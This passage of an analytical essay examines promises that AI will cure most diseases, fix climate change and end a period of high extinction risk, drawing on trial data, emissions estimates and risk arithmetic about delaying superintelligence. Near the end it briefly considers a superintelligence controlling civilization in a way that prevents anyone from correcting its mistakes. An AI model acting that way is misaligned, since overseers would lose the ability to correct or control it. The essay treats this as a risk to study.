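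Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that the first patient in that larger trial had received a dose. The company describes the trial as the first Phase 3 test of a drug from generative AI. If so, no such drug has yet completed the normal route to approval. Insilico hopes for approval in September 2030. On average, according to BIO, about 53% of drugs that enter Phase 3 are approved.

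One drug cannot show whether AI improves the odds in general. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted results from biotechnology companies built around AI. In Phase 1, 80–90% of their molecules succeeded, well above the historical average. In Phase 2, about 40% did, though the sample was small. If both rates held and AI made no difference in later stages, about 18% of such drugs would reach the market, more than double the usual share. But most of that improvement comes from Phase 1, which mainly shows that people can tolerate a drug. The evidence that AI-discovered drugs are better at treating disease is much weaker.

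### What instant discovery would save

Narasimhan's averages allow a simple estimate of how much time AI could save in two hypothetical cases. In the first, AI makes discovery instant but leaves everything after it unchanged. In the second, it also raises the success rate from 8% to 12%, which Narasimhan hopes to see.

| | Years from start to approval | Candidates tested in people per approved drug |
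|---|---|---|
| Today | 12 | 12.5 |
| Instant discovery | 8 | 12.5 |
| Instant discovery and 12% success | 8 | 8.3 |

Instant discovery would shorten the time it takes to develop a drug by a third. A higher success rate means fewer failures before a successful drug, though it doesn't speed up the development of that drug itself. Suppose a team tests one candidate at a time and needs three years to recognize each failure. At an 8% success rate, the team would spend about 35 years on failures before finding a drug that works, and at 12% it would spend 22. A company with enough money can test its candidates in parallel and avoid most of that wait.

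These figures are hard to fit into Amodei's timetable. If testing and approval take eight years, a cure has to enter testing within the first two years to arrive within ten, and if it fails there is no time for a second full attempt. If they take one year, as he assumes for very effective drugs, researchers can try several times. Curing most diseases within a decade therefore depends less on how fast AI finds drugs than on whether the drugs are good enough to need only short trials.

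Narasimhan expects the average to fall from 12 years to eight over the next decade, the same four-year saving that instant discovery would bring today. Even with a 12% success rate, companies would have to test almost seven times as many candidates to get ten times as many approvals, and they would need patients and hospitals for all those trials.

### The drug companies' objections

In early November 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that several drug executives were trying to dampen enthusiasm about AI curing disease. 东方财富网's *龙头药企高管集体为“AI治愈疾病”叙事降温* (2026) relays their remarks in Chinese. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said the company had asked roughly 50 AI firms to analyze some 10,000 compounds and had not gotten a usable drug. Pascal Soriot, the head of AstraZeneca, thought it was too early to claim that AI would cure cancer, because disease and biology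 are complicated. George Yancopoulos, chief scientific officer of Regeneron, said AI would not cut 15 years of work to five.

Shrivastav reports that Leiden also called the tech leaders' projections "complete BS". *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) reports that, a few days later, Eli Lilly's chief executive also disputed Amodei's medical claims. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, thinks eradicating cancer will take more than a decade and calls a cure for mental illness within a decade "absolute fantasy".

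The Vertex test is less damning than it sounds because the company's own chemists did not search the same compounds for comparison. Leiden makes a better argument in *Here's how we got our drug-trial success rate over 70%* (2026), which does not discuss AI. Leiden writes that more than 90% of drugs fail after entering clinical development. Vertex found that these drugs had usually hit their targets, but scientists had chosen the wrong targets. The company now works only on diseases where genetics or existing drugs have already confirmed the target. It reports a success rate above 70%, compared with 10% to 20% for the industry.

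If Leiden is right, AI could help enormously by choosing targets well, but if it only designs molecules faster, it will produce more drugs aimed at the wrong targets. Vertex raised its success rate partly by avoiding diseases whose causes nobody understands, but a promise to cure most diseases has to include those. Rentosertib is an early test of whether AI can choose a new target for a disease, since nobody had treated fibrosis by blocking TNIK before.

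Narasimhan's doubts carry particular weight because he sits on the board of the company whose chief executive he contradicts. He estimates that scientists understand about 5% of what happens in the human body. He argues that AI learns programming and language more easily because scientists understand those subjects far better. Pearlman, a scientist skeptical of AI companies' medical ambitions, similarly writes that engineers solve unknowns within a known framework, while in biology "even the framework is missing".

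These executives still find AI useful. Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, said that the company already uses it "for everything", including summaries of safety reports from 140 countries, and described the benefits as gradual. Potter (2026), in *AstraZeneca CEO*, reports that Soriot has said AI is cutting costs and improving success in trials. The executives object to the promised date and scale. They also run companies that profit from current drug development methods, so they may underestimate how quickly an outsider could change them.

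### Would much stronger AI change the answer?

Amodei's essay contains a reply to tests like Vertex's. He wrote that the most common misunderstanding of his view was to imagine AI "as merely a tool to analyze data", when he meant a virtual biologist that designs experiments, tells people or robots to run them and invents new methods. Firms that search a company's compounds are doing data analysis, so their failure is weak evidence about what such a biologist could do.

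The same reasoning weakens the evidence in AI's favor. Rentosertib also came from specialized tools, so its early results are a poor guide to what powerful AI would achieve. Amodei calls AlphaFold a proof of principle but admits that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. His tenfold forecast rests mainly on his reading of how past discoveries happened, and neither the failures nor the successes of today's tools test it directly.

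Stronger AI could shorten trials by finding more effective drugs. For rentosertib's Phase 3 trial, Insilico expects to need 26 months to enroll 320 patients, or about 12 a month, before the last of them begins a year of treatment. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a trial of a drug twice as effective would need about 80. At the same pace, doctors could enroll them in under seven months, and the trial would take about 20 months instead of 39. This supports Amodei's claim that weak drugs cause much of the delay. But researchers would still have to wait a year to see how patients' bodies respond, and such a small trial could easily miss a dangerous side effect. If 40 of the 80 patients took the drug, there would be a 67% chance that none of them had a reaction that affects one person in 100.

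Amodei also suggests changing how trials work by reducing bureaucracy, creating jurisdictions with lighter rules, and developing cell, animal or computer models that better predict what a drug will do in people. For drugs against aging, which could otherwise take decades to test, he wants reliable biological markers that show early whether a treatment is working. Narasimhan agrees that regulators might relax their requirements if researchers showed they could confidently predict how a drug will behave in the human body. To show this, they would have to compare many predictions with the results of real trials. Narasimhan does not expect researchers to be able to skip animal and human testing in the next decade.

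## The claim that AI will solve climate change

Curing Alzheimer's will require new discoveries, but engineers already know how to generate electricity without burning fossil fuels. Whether AI could solve climate change depends largely on how much of the remaining difficulty comes from a lack of inventions.

### What Altman, Schmidt and Hassabis said

In *The Intelligence Age*, a September 2024 essay about the prosperity he expects from AI, Altman predicted that "astounding triumphs", including "fixing the climate", would "eventually become commonplace". The technology writer Siegler, who quotes the passage, remarks that vague timelines like this one lower the risk of under-delivering. Altman's prediction was conditional on having both "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy", and if that energy were clean, much of the climate problem would already be solved.

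Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, spoke a month later, according to Elsayed-Ali (2025). TechSpot reports that, when asked whether the world could meet AI's energy needs without missing its conservation targets, he said the world would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". He did not say how likely AI was to solve it. Even if the world misses its goals, each additional ton of emissions adds to the warming. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, objects that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies. That is a reason to check Schmidt's argument, but it does not refute it.

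Hassabis made the strongest of the three claims in a 2025 interview with TIME, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). He did not think the world would solve climate change "in any other way, other than more technology, including AI assisted technologies", because he doubted that people would "get collective action together quick enough". He said he would be "very worried about society today" if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was coming, and he compared AI to the cavalry.

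Hassabis said that the world needs more technology and that AI would help to produce some of it. His worry about a future without AI makes this a claim that AI is needed. More recently, in an October 2026 interview, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, suggested that AI might offer a solution to the climate crisis, according to Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026).

### Hassabis's argument in steps

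The reasoning behind Hassabis's remarks has three steps:

1. Countries will not act together quickly enough to stop climate change.
2. Only better technology can then solve it.
3. AI will speed up that technology enough to matter.

So the world needs AI.

In the interview, Hassabis gave no evidence for the first step, but some critics of the AI industry accept part of it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence Won’t Solve Climate Change* grants that the world can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C and that current policies fall short of global targets. MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) reports on work with a climate simulator by John Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk, who expect 3.3°C of warming by 2100 even without an economic boom from AI. But they also find that a meaningful carbon price, with incentives for efficiency and renewable energy, could still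 hold warming below 2°C. The first step is therefore a forecast that governments will not adopt policies that would work.

This forecast also bears on AI safety. Hassabis told TIME that AI would help "if we build AI correctly", which he thinks requires international rules. At a summit in Paris in early 2025, he said that the world seemed to find such agreement very difficult. "Just look at climate," he told Axios (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*). Anyone who concludes from failed climate talks that the world needs AI should therefore also doubt that the world will manage AI well. Hassabis still hopes for cooperation on AI safety because it is "in everyone's self-interest" (Perrigo, 2025, *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI’s Endgame*), but a stable climate is in everyone's self-interest too.

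### Inventing clean energy and building it

James Temple disputed the second step in MIT Technology Review within a week of Altman's essay. Temple (2024) argued that nuclear plants, solar farms, wind turbines and batteries already provide all the technology needed to clean up the power sector, yet fossil fuels still generated 60% of US electricity. Temple blamed regulation as much as technology. Companies have invested trillions of dollars in power plants, steel mills and vehicles that still work, and few owners will write them off voluntarily. New wind and solar farms also provoke opposition from people whose views, money or traditions they threaten, and better ideas from an AI system would not settle those conflicts.

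The best reply is that cheaper clean energy makes the politics easier, as Temple concedes. Suppose an existing gas plant costs four cents to run per unit of electricity, and a new solar farm with batteries costs six cents, including construction. The owner will keep burning gas unless the government intervenes. If AI helps engineers bring the cost of the new plant down to three cents, the owner would save money by switching even if no carbon tax passed. Hassabis expects a far larger drop in cost. He told TIME that energy should cost "basically zero" if AI helped to solve fusion, batteries and superconductors.

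This reply is weaker for electricity than it looks. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025), a study that is optimistic about AI, predicts that AI will have a minimal effect on the adoption of solar and wind power because both are already so affordable and attractive. When clean power is cheap but builders still cannot get a permit or a grid connection, lowering its price further may not help much. Lower costs would matter more where clean methods remain expensive, as in Temple's examples of fertilizer and aviation.

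Temple's argument also covers only part of the problem. Stern and colleagues cite an estimate by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy. By this estimate, almost half of the cuts needed to reach net-zero emissions by 2050 will come from technologies now at the prototype or demonstration stage. So the world does need better technology, as Hassabis says. But these technologies have already been invented. Their developers now have to make them reliable and affordable, find investors and build them at scale, and AI can speed up only some of that work.

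The third step faces the same delays. Google DeepMind's GNoME program has identified more than two million theoretical crystal structures, over 45 times the number known before, and some could be useful in batteries or solar panels. Researchers still have to make these materials, test them and find a way to manufacture them. Sterman and Turliuk point out that AI raises emissions now, while any inventions have to go from laboratory to pilot plant to global use before they reduce emissions. Even if those inventions eventually offset the extra emissions, the ice sheets that melt in the meantime will not refreeze.

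### Estimated savings and estimated use

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. It projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of world demand. Their share in 2025 was about 1.7%, based on the world total of 28,600 TWh in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). AI accounts for only part of data centers' electricity use, but its part is growing quickly. Consumption by data centers that specialize in AI rose 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centers.

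The energy needed for each AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating a video, or having an AI agent carry out a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query. The kind of AI research that company leaders promise would be one of these energy-intensive tasks.

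Two research teams have estimated how much AI could reduce emissions. The IEA's *AI and climate change*, part of its 2025 study, estimates the effect of widely adopting existing AI applications. Stern and colleagues looked at electricity, meat and dairy, and cars, and included some discoveries that AI might make. The table gives both sets of results in billions of tons (Gt) of carbon dioxide or its equivalent.

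| Estimate | What it counts | Possible savings in 2035 | Data center emissions in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025 | Existing AI applications in sectors such as industry, transport and buildings | 1.4 Gt | About 0.35 to 0.47 Gt |
| Stern and colleagues, 2025 | AI in electricity, meat and dairy, and cars, including some new discoveries | 3.2 to 5.4 Gt | 0.4 to 1.6 Gt |

In both estimates, the savings are larger than the emissions from data centers. The IEA's latest figures barely change this. It still expects data centers to emit about 0.35 Gt in 2035, and it thinks well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of the energy the world's consumers use. But Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the IEA's conclusion that the possible cuts equal around 5% of energy-related emissions and are "far smaller than what is needed" to address climate change.

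The savings also depend on wide adoption of these applications. The IEA wrote in 2025 that there was "no momentum" to ensure this, and that the applications' total effect could be marginal. In a later survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier to using AI. Old equipment and fragmented data also hinder its use. AI's own climate applications therefore face the kind of obstacles that Temple described for wind farms.

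Stern and colleagues reach a higher figure partly because they include food. In their most optimistic scenario, 3.0 of the 5.4 Gt come from people replacing meat and dairy with alternative proteins, whose market share rises to between 27% and 50% by 2035. They rated each clean technology for cost, appeal and ease of access, then converted the ratings into market shares based on how similar products were adopted in the past. They assumed that AI would improve the taste and texture of alternative proteins and, in the optimistic scenario, make them as cheap as meat. The model estimates how many people would switch if that happened, but it does not test whether AI can make it happen. Without food, the savings would be 2.3 to 2.4 Gt.

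Neither estimate of savings subtracts the effect of faster economic growth. Sterman and Turliuk consider this growth the largest climate risk from AI. In their simulations, AI's own electricity use adds about 0.1°C of warming by 2100. If AI eventually makes the world economy 25% larger, people buy and travel more, and expected warming rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. The IEA expects a smaller effect because growth from AI would mostly occur in rich countries and in services that need little energy. It estimates that this growth could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. The IEA measures this increase and the 3% saving slightly differently, but they are close enough in size that growth could cancel the saving.

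Many AI enthusiasts expect far more growth than that. In the scenario Jones modeled, where AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, the economy after three years would be 25% larger than it would otherwise have been. Clean energy would have to spread very quickly to keep emissions from rising with it. A leader who promises both an economic boom and a stable climate is therefore relying on an energy breakthrough, and neither the IEA nor Stern and colleagues estimate the chance of one.

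### Which kind of AI produces the savings

The savings the IEA counts come from fairly ordinary improvements that don't require a frontier model. Software that finds methane leaks in satellite images lets companies repair them sooner. Better control of heating and cooling can save around 10% of the energy in a building that has a management system, and better routes and driving can make vehicles 5% to 10% more efficient.

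*The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) examines 154 claims that AI reduces emissions. The claims come from eight sources, including Google's and Microsoft's sustainability reports, two chapters by the IEA and the paper by Stern and colleagues. Joshi, a clean energy analyst, sorted them by type of AI and by the best evidence cited for each.

| Result | Share of the 154 claims |
|---|---|
| Traditional AI, such as prediction and image recognition | 97% |
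| General chatbots and similar consumer tools | 3% |
| Cited a published academic paper | 26% |
| Cited a company's website or report | 29% |
| Cited other sources, such as news media or nonprofits | 8% |
| Cited no evidence | 36% |

Only four claims concerned consumer tools, and all four came from a 2023 Microsoft document. One was that an AI assistant helps programmers write code faster, which is not a measured cut in emissions. Consumer tools are also likely to use most of AI's energy. Joshi cites scenarios by the energy company Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. People could therefore have most of the climate benefits described so far without most of AI's energy use.

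Joshi also traced Google's often-repeated claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030. It came from a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had based the figure on "experience with clients". Brandt and Lesser (2023), Google's sustainability chief and BCG's chair, wrote that enabling AI might prove "one of the most impactful climate actions we can take today".

In another case, Google reported that its tool for mapping solar potential would help partners avoid six million tons of emissions. The figure included emissions avoided by rooftop panels that people would have installed without the tool. Companies can make the same mistake when counting their own emissions. Sterman and Turliuk describe a technology firm that claimed carbon-free power for a data center because it bought electricity from an existing nuclear plant. The plant produced no more electricity than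 before, so other customers had to get their power elsewhere, much of it from coal and gas.

The audit counts claims, not tons of emissions, so one well-supported use of AI could outweigh a hundred weak ones. Joshi did not examine the models behind the global estimates, and his "traditional" category includes chatbots trained on a narrow set of documents, robotic laboratories and 17 claims whose type was unclear. Such a count cannot support his conclusion that a net climate benefit from AI is "utterly implausible". But the complaint that companies use the benefits of one technology to justify the energy use of another is well founded.

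The audit also has little bearing on the claims of Hassabis and Altman, who are talking about future systems that might make fusion power work or discover new materials. The IEA's estimate excludes breakthrough discoveries, so it cannot be used to judge how likely they are. The title of Heatmap News' *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026) suggests that some investors are willing to accept that uncertainty, but figures for today's leak detectors and heating controls cannot support their case.

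### Climate change as an existential risk

Schmidt said in 2022 that "we really will be toast" if people do not address climate change, according to CNBC's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt on the world's biggest problem* (2022). Sterman and Turliuk's list of the consequences of 3.6°C of warming includes higher seas, wildfires, extreme weather and crop losses, with harm to health, security and prosperity, but not human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization.

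Some academics rank the climate damage from AI above the danger of AI itself. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) call the reckless expansion of computing a bigger threat than an AGI apocalypse. They consider claims of an imminent apocalypse spurious, so their ranking does not depend on climate change being able to end humanity.

If warming causes enormous harm that humanity would survive, weighing a climate benefit against extinction risk takes the same moral judgment as weighing a cure for cancer against that risk. Warming could still raise the chance of extinction indirectly, for example by making war between nuclear powers more likely. In that case, AI would reduce existential risk by the small part of the nuclear risk that climate change causes, multiplied by the share of warming that AI prevents.

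## The claim that AI would end a period of high extinction risk

The most ambitious hope for advanced AI is that it will remove nearly all the dangers people face, including climate change. On this view, extinction risk is unusually high now, and if people managed to build a superintelligence safely, it would bring that risk close to zero. Unlike a cure for cancer, this benefit can be weighed directly against the chance that AI causes extinction.

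### A dangerous period that ends

David Thorstad, a philosopher, quotes a description of such a period in *High risk, low reward*. It comes from *Pale Blue Dot*, in which the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined many planets where intelligent life discovers the laws of nature and so gains the power to save and take lives on an enormous scale. Some civilizations place limits on what anyone may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit also thought that the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous, and that if humanity survived them, its descendants could spread through the galaxy. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that this was the most dangerous period "that we ever will encounter".

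The time of perils hypothesis holds that extinction risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives. Evidence that risk is high now does little to show that it will fall. If risk is high because people have invented nuclear weapons and learned to alter viruses, later inventions might raise it further. Someone who expects the risk to fall has to explain what will lower it, and superintelligence is one possible explanation.

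Whether humanity should hurry towards superintelligence depends on how the risks change over time. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks, also called step risks. A state risk grows the longer humanity stays in a given condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk comes from moving to a new condition, and waiting may raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged.

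Suppose villagers live beneath an active volcano and can escape only by crossing a stormy sea. The volcano is a state risk because it might kill them in any year they stay, and the crossing is a transition risk. Spending a year building a better boat would make the crossing safer, but they would live under the volcano for another year. They should keep building if the volcano is quiet and the boat is bad.

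The strongest argument that AI would make humanity safer is that superintelligence would end the period of high extinction risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that total risk would jump when people first built superintelligence and then probably stop rising. By then, either a catastrophe would have happened, or an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably pursues the goals people intended, would be powerful enough to prevent all the other catastrophes whose risks would otherwise accumulate.

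### Who makes the argument

Accelerationists have mostly argued for speed on grounds other than reducing extinction risk. Andreessen's manifesto lists pandemics, along with car crashes, among the causes of death that AI could fix. But it also lists "existential risk" among the names of a campaign against technology, which is hard to reconcile with arguing that AI is valuable because it lowers that risk. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, values the growth of intelligence itself. Its founders wrote that they had no particular allegiance to biological life, so human survival is unlikely to be their reason for wanting faster progress.

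Musk worries about extinction but has proposed settling Mars, rather than AI, as the escape. Thorstad notes that one of Musk's main reasons for wanting to settle Mars is that a catastrophe on one planet would not end a civilization that lives on two. Musk also said in 2023 that he would pause superintelligence if he could. Among the heads of frontier developers, Hassabis has come closer to the argument. He said he would be very worried about society if nothing as transformative as AI were coming, but he was discussing climate change and collective action and did not compare probabilities of extinction.

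In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) borrows Sagan's story but makes AI the danger. The essay opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". Amodei calls powerful AI a "rite of passage" that will test whether humanity is mature enough for its new power. He lists five dangers: AI systems with hostile goals, terrorists who use AI to cause destruction, dictators or companies who use it to seize power, economic disruption, and the side effects of very rapid change. He thinks the odds are good and expects a "hugely better world on the other side". But he also calls the passage inevitable, so he does not need to persuade anyone to choose it to escape other dangers.

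None of these statements gives the full argument, which comes mainly from people who study existential risk, many of whom also fear AI. Bostrom makes it in his book and in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. McAleese calls the threat from other new technologies the strongest argument for building superintelligence sooner. EA Forum's *Time of perils* reproduces the researcher Carl Shulman's list of seven reasons why extinction risk might approach zero within a few centuries. One is that aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI "and many other things".

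### When a year's delay lowers total risk

A short calculation shows how large the other risks would have to be for the argument to hold. Let r be the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. Let x be the chance that superintelligence destroys humanity if people launch it today, and x′ the chance if they launch it a year from now. Assume, as the argument requires, that if superintelligence does not destroy humanity, it removes every other risk.

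If people launch today, humanity survives with probability 1 − x. If they wait, humanity has to get through the year and then through the launch, so it survives with probability (1 − r)(1 − x′). Waiting is better when

x − x′ > r(1 − x′).

Unless AI is very dangerous, 1 − x′ is close to one, so a year's delay lowers total risk if it cuts AI risk by more than about r.

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* give a value for r. They are order-of-magnitude judgments rather than measurements, and they cover only existential catastrophes.

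| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next century | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.033% |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 | 0.033% |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 | 0.020% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
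| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Everything except AI | about 9% | 0.09% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | |

On these figures, a one-year delay lowers total risk if it reduces AI risk by more than 0.09 percentage points, or about one in 1,100. The reduction needed to justify a year's delay in curing cancer is slightly larger, at one in 800, if we count only people now living. If two years of the safety work that Amodei wants lowered AI risk from 10% to 9%, the reduction would be more than five times what is needed for a two-year delay to lower total risk.

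McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. That yearly reduction is 11 times the break-even figure. McAleese reports a ratio of about 300 because he compares it only with state risks such as nuclear war and asteroids, which add up to 0.003% a year. He writes that if those were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without accumulating much risk.

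The one-point figure has little support. McAleese calls it very uncertain but argues that it only has to be right to within a factor of ten, because the risks he compares differ by much more than that. This is true when the figure is compared with 0.003%, but when it is compared with the full 0.09%, a tenfold error would make the two almost equal.

A delay could make AI more dangerous. McAleese warns that if chips keep getting cheaper while people hold off on building superintelligence, more groups, including some without safety teams, will be able to afford to build it by the time someone does. A war between great powers during the delay could also end the cooperation that safety requires. In either case x′ could be higher than x, and then waiting would fail the test whatever the value of r.

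### Changing the inputs

The same reasoning shows how long a delay should last. Suppose that AI risk starts at 10% and shrinks by a fixed fraction k of itself every year. When AI risk is x, waiting another year removes about kx of it and adds about r(1 − x) in other risks. These are equal when x = r/(r + k), so the best time to launch is when AI risk has fallen to that level, or now if it is already lower.

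| Yearly risk that AI would remove | AI risk shrinks by a tenth each year | By a hundredth | By a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% (state risks only) | 58 years | 350 years | 1,230 years |
| 0.09% (all of Ord's non-AI risks) | 24 years | 19 years | No delay |
| 0.9% (ten times Ord's figure) | 2 years | No delay | No delay |

People who agree with Ord about other dangers could therefore favor a delay of a quarter of a century or none at all, depending on how quickly they think safety research works. Very slow progress is a reason not to wait, because humanity would face the other dangers for years and gain almost nothing. These delays maximize only the chance that humanity survives. Bostrom's 2026 model, which covers people alive today, also includes their deaths from aging and disease, so it gives more weight to speed.

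The table is also based on the assumption that the other risks stay constant from year to year, which fits asteroids better than engineered pandemics. McAleese treats synthetic biology and nanotechnology as transition risks, because the danger might come when people first gain a new capability. If so, delaying AI by a year would add little risk in most years, but a lot if the delay let the dangerous technology arrive before AI.

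Suppose that a biotechnology with a 1 in 30 chance of ending humanity is ten years away, and that a superintelligence launched today would have a 10% chance of ending humanity but, if it didn't, would make the biotechnology safe. Launching today gives a 90% chance of survival. If people wait until after the biotechnology arrives, humanity has to survive both, so waiting helps only if the extra years bring AI risk below 6.9%. If all three of Ord's larger non-AI dangers would come before the superintelligence, AI risk would have to fall below 1.7%.

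This is the strongest numerical case for hurrying, and it depends on the order in which technologies arrive. McAleese points out that people could change that order by slowing the dangerous biotechnology instead, which would leave more time for AI safety. He concedes that the international coordination this requires may be hard to achieve.

### What AI would have to do about each danger

The calculation assumes that superintelligence would remove all of r. This is more plausible for some dangers than for others, and AI may make some of them worse in the meantime.

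Engineered pandemics account for more than a third of Ord's estimate of non-AI risk. In the list that the EA Forum reproduces, Shulman expects cheap detection, barriers and sterilization to make civilization immune to biological threats. AI could help design sensors that recognize a new pathogen and air filters that stop it, but people would still have to make and install them in most of the places where strangers meet. Another possibility is to stop anyone from making the pathogen, but McAleese thinks this might require universal surveillance or much better global coordination if almost anyone could cause a catastrophe with synthetic biology. An AI that did this would need access to laboratories in every country, including countries that distrust whoever built it.

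AI could also help someone make the pathogen. Terrorists who use AI to cause destruction are second on Amodei's list of dangers, and Quartz names bioterror first among the risks in his essay. This affects the calculation because r should include only dangers that would exist without AI progress. If half of Ord's 1 in 30 came from AI systems that help attackers, a pause in AI would also hold back that half, and the break-even figure would drop from 0.09 to about 0.07 percentage points.

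Nuclear war is a different kind of problem because the weapons already exist and governments have chosen to keep them. AI would have to persuade those governments to disarm, enforce an agreement between them, or make sure that people could survive a war. Shulman's list covers the last two: AI police systems that enforce treaties, and technology that makes neutral countries immune to nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause). AI might well speed up the engineering needed to survive a nuclear winter, such as producing food without sunlight. But nuclear powers would have to agree to let AI enforce a treaty on them, and they could refuse.

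AI could also make nuclear war more likely. Amodei asks whether a country with powerful AI could dominate the world militarily. A rival that expected this might attack while it still could. An AI system that could find hidden missile submarines would give both sides reason to fear a first strike. By Ord's estimate, nuclear war also poses little existential risk, so there is little for AI to remove. If nuclear war were the only other danger, delaying AI by a year would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the existential risk from AI by one in 100,000.

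Asteroids are the easiest case technically. Astronomers have to find a large object years ahead so that engineers can push it off course. NASA did this with a small asteroid in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it. Ord puts the risk at one in a million per century, so removing it would justify almost no extra AI risk. Thorstad adds that Ord and other leading researchers oppose work on deflection because someone could use the same technology to steer an asteroid towards Earth. An AI that made deflection easier might therefore raise the risk from asteroids.

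Almost 60% of Ord's non-AI risk comes from his two remaining categories, unforeseen dangers and a mixture of others. Nobody can say what AI would have to do about an unforeseen danger. A superintelligence might notice such a danger first, but it might also create one, since new technologies are the most likely source and AI companies promise to produce them much faster. If AI compressed a century of discovery into a decade, as Amodei predicts for biology, humanity could face a century's worth of transition risks in that decade, which is the kind of danger Amodei lists fifth.

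### How far the risk must fall

Thorstad argues that surviving a time of perils is enormously valuable only if that period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. He starts with a simple model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same chance, r, of ending in extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century, however long humanity could in principle last. Preventing a catastrophe this century adds little value, because another will probably follow soon.

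He then assumes that the risk falls after a number of dangerous centuries. The table gives the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, in multiples of v.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The largest value requires extinction risk to fall 2,000-fold within two centuries and then stay that low. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect this and finds each too weak.

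Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad objects that they do not explain how this would cut risk so sharply. For example, if nations acted as one, they would consider everyone's lives rather than only those of their own citizens. That would make the stakes only 20 times larger for a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than seven times larger for India and China, which each have more than 15%.

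The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, because people who already have plenty gain less from consuming more and have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from new technology rather than consumption. He also doubts that countries would spend enough, since each would rather let others pay for everyone's safety.

Musk's plan to settle Mars would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 per century. A hostile superintelligence or a group spreading a lethal virus could also reach Mars. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but people will not build them for many millennia.

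Thorstad sets the argument from AI aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. If he is right about wisdom, wealth and space, people who believe in a time of perils have to rely more heavily on AI. AI does well on his condition about timing, since superintelligence might arrive within years rather than centuries. His other condition, that risk stay low, is harder to meet. Following Bostrom, Thorstad describes the idea as putting civilization under the control of a single entity that can manage existential risks. Shulman imagines the same AI police systems enforcing treaties for billions of years.

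A power strong enough to stop every future catastrophe could also prevent anyone from correcting its mistakes. Amodei lists the use of AI to seize power as his third danger, and a permanent dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe. If nobody gained that much control, an aligned superintelligence in one country would not stop another country from building a dangerous one, and the risk might never fall far enough to end the period of high extinction risk.

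Readers of Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) challenged his assumption that some constant risk remains after the period of high risk ends. One commenter calculated that even a 0.01% risk per century would leave almost no chance of surviving ten billion years, and called this absurd. The commenter argued that engineers routinely make aircraft and computers thousands of times more reliable, and that people trying to survive should be able to do the same for civilization. Thorstad replied that humanity has a chance of lasting forever only if the risk keeps shrinking, quickly and indefinitely. He accepted that this could happen but asked what would cause it.

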